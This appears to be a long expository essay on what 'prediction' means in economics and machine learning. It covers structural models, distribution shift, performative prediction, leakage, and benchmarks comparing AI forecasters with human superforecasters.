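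Christopher Sims (1980) criticized the assumptions of the large macroeconomic models under the heading "Incredible identification". To separate supply from demand in market data, an economist needs something that affects one and not the other. Sims pointed out that even the weather in Brazil may affect both the supply of coffee and the demand for it. A frost there reduces supply, but Americans who read about it may also rush out to buy coffee before the price goes up. When people look ahead, almost anything that helps them predict prices can affect their behaviour. Sims estimated a system of six economic variables without the usual theoretical restrictions, although the Lucas critique applies to that kind of system too.

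Rust (2013), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, contrasts Wolpin with the economist Charles Manski, who worries that researchers draw exact and confident conclusions about policy from poorly supported assumptions. Manski prefers to assume as little as possible and report a range of answers, but the range can be too wide to be useful. When he applied this approach to income tax, he could not say whether higher rates would make people work more or less. Rust mostly sides with Wolpin, arguing that somebody has to make the decision anyway and that an economist can vary her assumptions to see how much they matter. But he accepts that Manski has identified a real fault, and he has met modellers who seemed to confuse their models with reality.

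Rust's own footnotes give Manski some support. Edward Prescott used a model of the whole economy to estimate that a 1% rise in after-tax pay leads people to work nearly 3% more. Rust notes that this is far above anything found in studies of individual workers. A finance minister considering a tax cut would get very different advice depending on which estimates the advisers used.

### Losing to a naive rule

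Economists' forecasts have often done no better than rules that contain no economics. In *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, Christ (1951) revised a model of sixteen equations by Lawrence Klein, one of the founders of large-scale economic modelling. Christ tested the revised model on 1948 and found that, on the whole, it did no better than naive rules, such as assuming that next year's figure will be the same as this year's.

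In a famous 1983 study, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested several models that explained the value of the dollar by factors such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Over periods of up to a year, none reliably predicted the exchange rate better than assuming it would stay where it was. This was true even though Meese and Rogoff used the actual later values of the inputs, which no real forecaster would have had.

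Exchange rates are hard to forecast partly because currency traders use whatever they know as soon as they know it, so today's rate already reflects most of what anybody can foresee. The best forecast may then be close to "no change" even if economists understand exactly what moves the rate. But this doesn't explain why the models failed even when given the actual later values of their inputs, so Meese and Rogoff's result is fair evidence that the fitted relations themselves were poor or unstable.

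A large model can also lose to a naive rule at forecasting because it has many numbers to estimate from a few decades of data, as happened to the true model of the kiosk with four days of data. By 1976 Lucas considered the success of the big forecasting models beyond question, though he attributed some of it to the forecasters' running corrections. A structural model that loses to a naive rule may still be useful for policy. The rule that unemployment will stay at 5% predicts the same unemployment whatever inflation rate the minister chooses, so it can't help him choose one. But the loss removes one reason to trust the structural model, so its supporters need other evidence, such as a trial.

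### Accuracy as an aim in itself

Some economists now think the profession has undervalued accurate prediction. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, proposes a branch of economics that judges models mainly by their accuracy on new data. He argues that accurate prediction is a legitimate scientific aim even when nobody can explain how the model works. In the cases he reviews, machine learning predicts what shoppers will buy better than standard econometric models do, and predicts near-term unemployment better than expert forecasters do. Tax authorities also use it to find likely evaders. For exchange rates, the improvement is modest.

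Pereira is only partly right to cite Friedman as a forerunner. Friedman made prediction the test of a theory, but he cared about predicting the consequences of changes in circumstances, which held-out error does not measure. Pereira accepts that the Lucas critique still applies and that accuracy can fall when the economy changes, and he wants predictive models to work alongside theory and causal analysis.

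With that concession, Pereira's case is sound for the many decisions that resemble taking an umbrella, such as a tax agency's choice of whom to audit. He also mentions using demand predictions to support pricing, which is riskier. A shop may raise its prices in December, when it expects more customers, which makes the season a confounder.

Machine-learning prediction can also help economists estimate the effects of a change. Pereira describes a minimum-wage study in which Cengiz and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workers the law was likely to affect. Researchers can use this prediction to decide whose jobs and pay to follow when they estimate the law's effect. Errors in the prediction make that estimate less precise, but they don't lead researchers to mistake an association for a cause.

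Liang puts more weight on explanation. She thinks a model that identified how countries escape poverty would be more valuable than one that correctly predicted which countries will, because a government could use the explanation to bring about development that would not otherwise happen. An investor choosing where to put her money might reasonably prefer the predictive model.

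## When the setting changes or the prediction changes it

Held-out error measures how well a model predicts new cases from the conditions that produced its data. Suppose the kiosk owner opens a second kiosk in a railway station and uses the rule she fitted in the park. Her held-out days all come from the park, so they are a poor guide to her errors at the station. The features may differ, for instance if the station hall gets hotter than any day in her ledger. The relation between the features and sales may also differ, since commuters in a hurry might buy the same number of cones in any weather. Either kind of *distribution shift* can make a rule inaccurate even if it predicted the held-out days well.

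### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the current week's share from people's Google searches.

Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They checked how well each query, on its own, matched the CDC's figures for 128 weeks in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. Then they added up the 45 best queries and fitted a single equation for all the regions:

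logit(share of visits) = α × logit(share of searches) + error

Logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is the number they estimated. They tested the equation on 42 later weeks that they had not used in any earlier step. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across the nine regions.

This was a careful test, but the query "high school basketball" was a warning sign. It ranked among the top 100 queries because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The engineers left it out of the final model, but a search through 50 million candidates was bound to find other queries that rise in winter for reasons unrelated to flu.

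A new strain of flu caused a pandemic in the spring of 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the CDC, found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the correlation between Google Flu Trends' estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.91 until March 2009 but 0.29 between March and August. They left out two weeks of exceptional media attention, so the headlines of those weeks don't explain the drop. Almost half the search volume in the model came from queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than the earlier relation between searches and flu implied. People with flu may also use different search terms in spring.

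Google refitted the model in September 2009, using data from the first wave. This raised its correlation for that wave to 0.95, but that was accommodation. The autumn wave was a fairer test, since most of it came after the refit, and the new model's correlation was 0.99. The original model's correlation had recovered to 0.92 by then, but the model still greatly underestimated the level of illness.

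The new model later failed in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–2013 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model also placed that winter's peak three weeks late. Over the same years, a simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends.

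News about flu may have led healthy people to search for it, but that would not explain overestimates that lasted two years. One likely cause is that Google changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

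The search data were still useful, since combining them with the CDC's delayed reports gave an average error of 0.23 points, lower than either source alone. Yang, Santillana and Kou also combine past flu figures with searches in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. The official figures keep correcting such a model as search habits change.

### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

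Economists often hope that a theory will protect a model against this kind of failure. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2023) by predicting the guaranteed amount of money a person would accept instead of a lottery ticket, a problem from an earlier section. They collected 44 sets of answers from 14 published papers. Each set came from a different group of people, called a subject pool, and contained about 2,750 answers on average.

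They compared two economic models with two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression. One economic model was the classic kind, with a single number for the person's attitude to risk. The other was *cumulative prospect theory*, which grew out of work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and allows people to misjudge probabilities. In this model, people treat a probability p as if it were

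δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ and γ are numbers that the economist fits to the data. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 1% chance counts as 9%. Someone who is otherwise indifferent to risk would then value a 1% chance of $100 at about $9 instead of $1.

When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested each method on the same pool, both flexible methods narrowly beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. They then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another. To make the pools comparable, they divided each error by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the new pool.

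| Method | Average error in its own pool, relative to the forest | Error in a new pool, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |

In a new pool, the forest's best results were as good as prospect theory's, but its worst were far worse. Andrews and colleagues found that its error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower.

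To check whether the forest had learned quirks of the people in its training pool, Andrews and colleagues looked at 30 pools from a single study of different countries, in which nearly everybody had valued the same 27 lotteries. There, the ranges of error for all the methods were almost identical before dividing by the best achievable error, and only a modest gap remained afterward. So the forest predicted fairly well for new people and did badly mainly when the lotteries were new.

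This is partly because a forest's prediction is always an average of outcomes from its training data. If nobody in the training pool asked for more than $50, the forest will never predict more than $50, even for a ticket with a prize of $10,000. Prospect theory's formula gives a value for any prize. The formula could be wrong for large prizes, but in these data it predicted better than the forest.

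The result has limits. Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe choices between lotteries, so it had an advantage on this problem. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools instead of one. With enough varied data, a flexible method doesn't need to extrapolate as much.

Theory and flexible fitting can also be combined. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. The network priced options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data.

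### Causes or all the features

Another idea for making models work better in new settings is to use only features that cause the outcome. In a town of flats with no lawns, the number of mowers is useless for predicting ice cream sales, but hot weather still makes people want ice cream. A theorem supports this idea. Suppose that a model includes every direct cause of the outcome, and that these causes produce the outcome in the same way in the new setting. If the features can change by any amount, the model that uses only these causes has the smallest possible worst-case error.

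In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 real problems in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each problem, they trained models in some settings and tested them in others. For diabetes, for example, the settings were groups of people of different races. Using published research, they classed education, sex, marital status and past smoking as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classed obesity as arguably causal, since it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.

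In all 16 problems, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original and new settings. In seven problems, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. In all five problems that included effects of the outcome, such as heart disease when predicting diabetes, adding them improved accuracy in new settings.

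Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each problem, in case they had misclassified some features. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. There, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new setting, even though that skill is clearly a cause of a correct answer.

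This is consistent with the results on lotteries, because Andrews and colleagues gave every method the same inputs and varied the kind of function, while Nastl and Hardt varied the inputs. An analyst could apply both findings by using all her features in a model whose form comes from a sound theory.

As Nastl and Hardt point out, this finding does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's conditions rarely hold in such data. Researchers seldom record every cause, and the features of two groups of Americans differ only by limited amounts. Often the new setting contains the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same features have the same risk in both places, the best prediction for each person is the same, and every informative feature helps.

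Zuo and Wang (2026) later explained the result in more detail in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, showing that a non-causal feature can stand in for an unrecorded cause. In their example, the outcome is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but the data contain only C₂ and a proxy, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise. The causes and noise terms are independent, each with variance 1.

An analyst who uses only C₂ has an average squared error of 2, which comes from the missing cause, C₁, and the noise. If she also uses the proxy, X, she can add X and C₂ to get C₁ plus some noise. Half of this sum is her best estimate of C₁, and using it reduces her error to 1.5. The table gives her expected error, calculated from these equations, if she fits both models in the original setting and the setting then changes.

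| Change in the new setting | Recorded cause only | Recorded cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hidden cause is 2 units higher on average | 6 | 2.5 |
| Proxy has extra noise with a standard deviation of 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps a great deal if the hidden cause changes, but it does harm if the proxy itself becomes unreliable, as might happen when a hospital changes how it measures the proxy. Zuo and Wang therefore inspect the features in the new setting before any outcomes are known. A proxy with extra noise varies more than before, so a program can learn when to drop it. This improved predictions in two real applications, though only slightly in one. They also prove that the method cannot work if a change in the hidden cause and a change in the proxy affect the features in the same way.

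In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders, such as state rules on who may receive food stamps. When unrecorded factors like these differ between places, a model restricted to stable relationships throws away information that features carrying traces of the hidden factors help to recover.

Other researchers think the tests were too easy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many standard data sets contain no change that would reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on an unstable association. It proposes looking for natural interventions, such as the pandemic that exposed the flaws in Flu Trends. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that averages can hide failures. Widely used tests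 contained groups of cases, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which the models that were more accurate in the original setting were less accurate in the new one. Because the researchers used a method designed to find such groups, their results show that these failures exist, but not how likely an analyst is to meet one.

These objections are fair, but they leave open what an analyst should do when she doesn't know how the new setting will differ. A few cases with known outcomes from the new setting would help. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider an analyst with plenty of old data, a little new data and several candidate models based on partial knowledge of the causes. For linear models, they prove that the number of new cases she needs to pick the best candidate grows in proportion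 to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next best. If the difference is ten times smaller, she needs about ten times as many cases. Large shifts tend to make the candidates' errors differ more, so causal knowledge is most useful when the setting changes a great deal, and she gains little by choosing well when the change is small.

### Language models and unpublished experiments

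Language models have made it easy to test whether a fitted model can also predict the effect of an intervention, because a researcher can describe an experiment in words and ask for the result. Liang lists replacing human subjects among the early uses of these models in economics.

In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. In a typical experiment, researchers show some people a message and compare their opinions with those of people who did not read it. Hewitt's team had the language model GPT-4 simulate the answers of many kinds of Americans, with and without the message, and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For experiments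 whose results had not been published in time to be in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

GPT-4 could not have memorised those unpublished results, so this is good evidence that a fitted model can predict some effects. The earlier argument about observational data still holds, because GPT-4's training text includes reports of similar experiments. The model could therefore generalise from interventions that other people had already tried.

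Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages change opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the real effect. GPT-4's predictions were too large on average. This matters little when a campaign is choosing the most persuasive of several messages, but a great deal when it is deciding whether any of them is worth the cost. The predictions were less accurate for another nine very large studies, some of which measured what people did outside a survey.

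In 2025, Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 published psychology experiments with three language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, but the effects were usually larger than in people. When the original study had found no effect, the models still produced one in most cases, which would mislead anyone using them to screen out treatments that don't work.

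In another 2025 project, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models supplied with detailed information about particular people. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less. The detailed information also did little to improve predictions of the average answer. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a reaction to a message in a survey is a fairly familiar kind of effect, so predicting it well is weak evidence that a model can predict, for example, the effects of a tax that no country has tried.

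### When the prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a customer will default, it may charge her a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make her more likely to default. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Moritz Hardt and colleagues named this *performative prediction*. Unlike weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, many predictions about people affect what those people do or how others treat them. The Lucas critique is about people's responses to a change of policy, whereas performative prediction is about responses to the prediction itself or to a decision based on it.

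Suppose that all the bank's customers are alike, and that the actual risk of default is

0.1 + 0.5 × predicted risk

If the bank predicts a default risk of 0.2, it charges everyone a rate that makes the actual risk 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the prediction is exactly right. If it had predicted a risk of 0 and charged the lowest rate, the actual risk would have been only 0.1. Among 1,000 customers, the accurate prediction causes 100 more defaults than the prediction of 0 would have.

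The bank could not discover this by checking its records. All its past customers paid the rate that went with a prediction of 0.2, and a fifth of them defaulted, in both the training data and the test data. The bank needs to predict the effect of a lower rate, which it could do by offering the lowest rate to some customers chosen at random.

Refitting the model on newer data doesn't help either. Suppose the bank starts with a prediction of 0 and each year predicts the previous year's default rate.

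| Year | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |

Each year the prediction moves half the remaining distance to 0.2, and more customers default. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, as 0.2 is here. They show that repeated refitting leads to a stable model under certain conditions, roughly that the outcome doesn't respond too strongly to the prediction.

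They call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error once we take its own effects into account, and in this example the optimal prediction is different from the stable one. Let p be the predicted risk and r the actual risk, and code a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. The average squared error is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = r − 2rp + p²

Substituting r = 0.1 + 0.5p gives an error of 0.1 + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 0. The stable prediction of 0.2 has an error of 0.16, and the prediction of 0 has an error of 0.1, even though a tenth of the customers still default. The prediction of 0 is biased, but it makes the outcome easier to predict because fewer customers default.

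In this case the prediction with the lowest error also happens to be the best for the customers. If the risk were 0.1 + 0.9p, the bank could predict that everybody will default and charge a rate so high that everybody does. Its average error would be zero, lower than with any other prediction. An analyst who cares about the customers therefore has to measure defaults as well as errors.

### Accurate models that harm patients

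Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in 2025 that medical prediction models can do harm and still look accurate afterwards. In one of their examples, a model predicts short survival for cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, because these patients tend to die sooner. Doctors may then decide to spare them radiotherapy, a demanding treatment, even though fast-growing tumours can respond best to it.

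Suppose a hospital gave radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survived for six months. The hospital then adopts a model fitted to these records and stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of surviving that long is below 50%.

| | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival after the hospital adopts the model |
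|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Thirty more patients die within six months, yet the model separates survivors from the others better. Its AUC, the measure used in the pneumonia project, rises from 0.60 to 0.77. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

The asthma rule's failure would have been easier to see, because more of the asthmatics sent home would have died than it predicted. In this case, the patients who miss the treatment die early, as the model predicted.

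The hospital would notice a problem if it also checked *calibration*. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. After the change, only 10% of them do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it is useless for choosing treatments. If 40% of the patients with a given score survived before and 40% survive now, using the model has not improved their survival.

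That conclusion holds when the purpose of the decision is to change the predicted outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that a hip or knee replacement does not affect survival after the first month, so their model could stay perfectly calibrated and still spare people a painful operation they would not live long enough to benefit from. For a treatment meant to prolong life, a hospital needs to compare how long patients live with and without the model, and the most reliable way to do that is to choose at random which doctors use it.

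### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that a public forecast about society can be correct even if people react to it, provided that the forecaster allows for the reaction.

Suppose farmers plant more potatoes when they expect a high price, and a large harvest lowers the price. Let next year's price per sack, in dollars, be 9 − 0.5 × the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes $8, farmers plant so much that the price is $5, and if she publishes $4, they plant so little that it is $7. A forecast of $6 is correct, because it leads to a price of $6.

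This works for much more complicated reactions too. Suppose the price always lies between zero and some maximum, and a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the price. If the forecast is zero, the actual price can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is the maximum, the price can't be higher. So for some forecast in that range, the two must be equal. Herbert Simon, a colleague of Grunberg and Modigliani, made a similar argument about election forecasts the same year.

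The argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is harder. The forecaster has to know how farmers would respond to forecasts she has never published, which requires predicting an effect. She might instead find the correct forecast by trial and error over several years, as the bank did, if the farmers' behaviour stays the same long enough.

There may also be several correct forecasts. If depositors believe a forecast that nobody will withdraw money from a bank tomorrow, they leave their money there. If they believe a forecast that everybody will withdraw, they rush to get their money out. Either forecast comes true if depositors believe it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the first.

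If a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a city closes an old bridge whenever its engineer puts the chance of a deadly collapse this year above 10%. The chance is 30% if the bridge stays open and zero if it closes. If she announces a figure above 10%, the city closes the bridge and the chance falls to zero. If she announces 10% or less, the bridge stays open and the chance is 30%. Every figure she could announce is therefore wrong. She can still give the city a correct answer by stating the chance for an open bridge and the chance for a closed one.

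## How success is measured under each meaning

How people test a prediction depends on what kind it is. An analyst checks a fitted prediction against the recorded outcomes of cases she kept back. A physicist checks a derived prediction against a measurement. To check a predicted effect, a researcher compares people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, in the invented hospital of the last section, the cancer model's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.77 while thirty more patients died.

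### Held-out error

Suppose the kiosk owner has records of a hundred days. She fits her rule to eighty of them and finds that its sales predictions for the other twenty are off by 8 cones on average. She can expect a similar average error on new days if conditions stay the same, but she can't use that figure to judge the effect of a higher price.

Twenty days is a small sample, so a few unusual ones could make the rule look better or worse than it is. *Cross-validation* uses every day in the ledger for testing. The owner predicts each fifth of the days with a rule fitted to the rest, as the scikit-learn function in the first section does, and averages the five errors.

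An error also needs a yardstick. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time. Liang describes a measure called *completeness*, which Fudenberg and colleagues proposed:

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

Suppose the owner's average squared error is 100 if she always guesses her average sales and 55 if she uses her rule, and that no function of temperature could get below 40. Her rule is then 75% complete, because it achieves 45 of the 60 points of possible reduction. If it were 99% complete, a better function of temperature would barely reduce her error, and to predict much better she would need to record something else, such as whether the schools were closed. Researchers rarely know the lowest achievable error, so they often substitute the error of a flexible machine learning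 model. By this standard, according to Liang, economic models are nearly complete in several laboratory tasks, such as predicting how people value simple lotteries.

Held-out error is a fair estimate of a model's error on new data only if the analyst did not use the test data to choose the model. If a hundred models each answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will probably get about 62 right, but it will get only about 50 right on new questions. Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, guards against this by keeping two sets of test cases. Contestants can see their rank on one set throughout the contest, but Kaggle picks the winners using the other. Malik reports in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* that some contestants fell a very long way in the final ranking. Researchers who compete for years on the same standard test set run a similar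 risk. They could avoid it by using each test set only once, but Malik thinks this would waste too much data.

### Cases that resemble one another

Malik's main worry about cross-validation is that the cases in a data set often depend on one another. An earlier section split the expected squared error on a new case into noise, bias² and variance. That formula assumes that the new case is independent of the training data. If it isn't, there is a fourth term:

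expected error = noise + bias² + variance − 2 × covariance of outcome and prediction

When the same chance factors tend to move the prediction and the outcome in the same direction, their covariance is positive, which makes the measured error smaller.

For example, heatwaves last several days, so ice cream sales on neighbouring days are similar. Suppose daily sales have a variance of 100, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring days and 0.64 between days two apart. The owner holds out some days at random and predicts sales on each by averaging the day before and the day after. The noise is 100, the bias is zero, the variance of her predictions is 82 and their covariance with actual sales is 80. Her expected squared error is 100 + 82 − 2 × 80 = 22.

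Her error will be higher than 22 when she uses her records to decide how much ice cream to order, because that figure applies only to filling in a day missing from the ledger. To predict tomorrow's sales, she has today's figure but not the day after tomorrow's, and the lowest error she can reach is 36. For a day next month, she has neither neighbouring day's figure, and the lowest error is about 100.

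A split by time gives a more realistic estimate of how well the rule will predict. The owner fits her rule to June and July and tests it on late August, leaving a gap so that no test day is close to a training day. If the data contain several records from each person, the analyst should split by person instead. Malik cites research on programs that use sensor data to recognise what people are doing. One program was right more than 95% of the time when researchers split the records at random, but only about 78% of the time when they tested it on people whose records were not in the training data. With the random split, the program could use what it had learned about how particular people move.

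Sometimes no way of splitting the data gives a reliable estimate of the error. Suppose all hundred days come from a summer when a festival filled the park. However the owner divides them, every test day shares the festival with every training day. Malik shows that when all the cases are equally correlated with one another, every form of cross-validation underestimates the error, and only new data can help. An analyst can usually tell from the held-out error that she chose the wrong kind of function, but if she is wrong about the dependence between her cases, that error is misleading.

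Even a careful split by time protects only against dependence between the training and test data. Google Flu Trends passed its test on 42 later weeks but failed when a new strain of flu appeared.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a model's training or test includes information the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The count depends on where people have looked, and in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they guess that it is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies examined. The rate varies a great deal, though. One review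 of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one of brain imaging found them in 18 of 122.

Some of these studies had no separate test data, and others separated the data too late. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients and 10,000 measurements of each, all random numbers. By luck, the best of these measurements will have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the patients' recovery. If she picks the best ten and only then divides the patients into training and test groups, her choice already depends on the test patients' data. The model will seem to work on the test patients, although it cannot predict recovery.

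A feature can also reveal the answer, such as an insulin prescription in a model meant to detect undiagnosed diabetes. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test cases come from a different population than the one the researcher makes claims about. Malik gives an example from Cohen and Ruths, whose classifiers of Twitter users were over 90% accurate on the sort of users researchers usually select, but barely 65% accurate on a more representative sample.

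Leakage can change a field's conclusions. Four papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four. One team filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and two others reused a data set with the same kind of flaw. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were in the code and data, so readers could not have spotted them from the papers alone.

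### Questions that are still open

Language models create a special problem of leakage. Their training text includes news up to some date, so a model that correctly "forecasts" the winner of an old election may simply remember it. Researchers can choose events from after that date, but a model that searches the web may still find an article written after the event. Some papers claim that language models match *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting site Metaculus says it distrusts these claims because the papers tested the models on questions that already had answers, and many of them report problems with leakage.

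Asking a model about events that have not happened yet removes the risk that the answers are in its training data, as the research group Epoch AI notes. Gayo-Avello wanted the same test for people who claimed to predict elections from Twitter.

Metaculus holds tournaments of this kind. *FutureEval spring results* describes one that ran from January to April 2026, with questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the AI programs, or "bots", and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on other questions. If an event happens, the bots' score for that question is

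100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores since 2024. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given the true outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 50% |
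|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to tell apart from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

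Other evidence also indicates that the gap has nearly closed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest between people and bots. On ForecastBench, another test with open questions, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language models in October 2025 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

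Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone, and the Institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare new systems with them. The Institute acknowledged that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

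Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from such markets and similar forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the crowd's estimate from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse on these questions than the estimate they had seen. None did demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of tests. The median superforecaster and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came closest to doing so. A good score on these questions may therefore come mostly from the crowd's estimate, for humans as well as AI systems.

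The Metaculus result is the strongest evidence because the professionals answered the same questions at the same time. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. There is less evidence for longer-term questions because they take years to resolve.

### A value and an error bar

A physicist with a derived prediction states a value and an uncertainty before anybody makes the measurement. Afterwards she divides the gap between the two values by their combined uncertainty:

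|predicted − measured| / √(prediction's uncertainty² + measurement's uncertainty²)

Physicists conventionally count a prediction as agreeing with a measurement if the two differ by less than about twice their combined uncertainty. The predicted and measured magnetism of the muon, for example, differ by 0.6 times their combined uncertainty.

How much a measurement's agreement with a theory counts as evidence depends on what rival theories predicted. In 1919 the 4-inch telescope at Sobral and the telescope at Principe both gave deflections that agreed with Einstein's prediction of 1.75 arcseconds, but the Sobral result was much more precise. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Sobral result is about 80 million times more probable under Einstein's value than under the Newtonian value of 0.87, while the Principe result is less than four times more probable. The figure of 80 million is too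 high to take literally because it ignores errors that shift every plate the same way. Still, the comparison shows why a single precise measurement can decide between two theories, while a rough one that also agrees with the prediction hardly helps.

The test depends on the physicist estimating her uncertainties honestly. If she can widen her error bars after seeing the result, almost any theory will pass. The error bars can also be too narrow, as they were in the 2020 prediction of the muon's magnetic moment.

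### Whether a held-out test counts as a novel prediction

Held-out data are use-novel because the analyst did not use them to choose the function. Liang compares testing on such data to testing an economic theory on a new data set. The comparison is fair with respect to overfitting. But Andrews and colleagues point out that in the standard test the training and test cases come from the same distribution, whereas theorists usually hope their theories will hold more widely.

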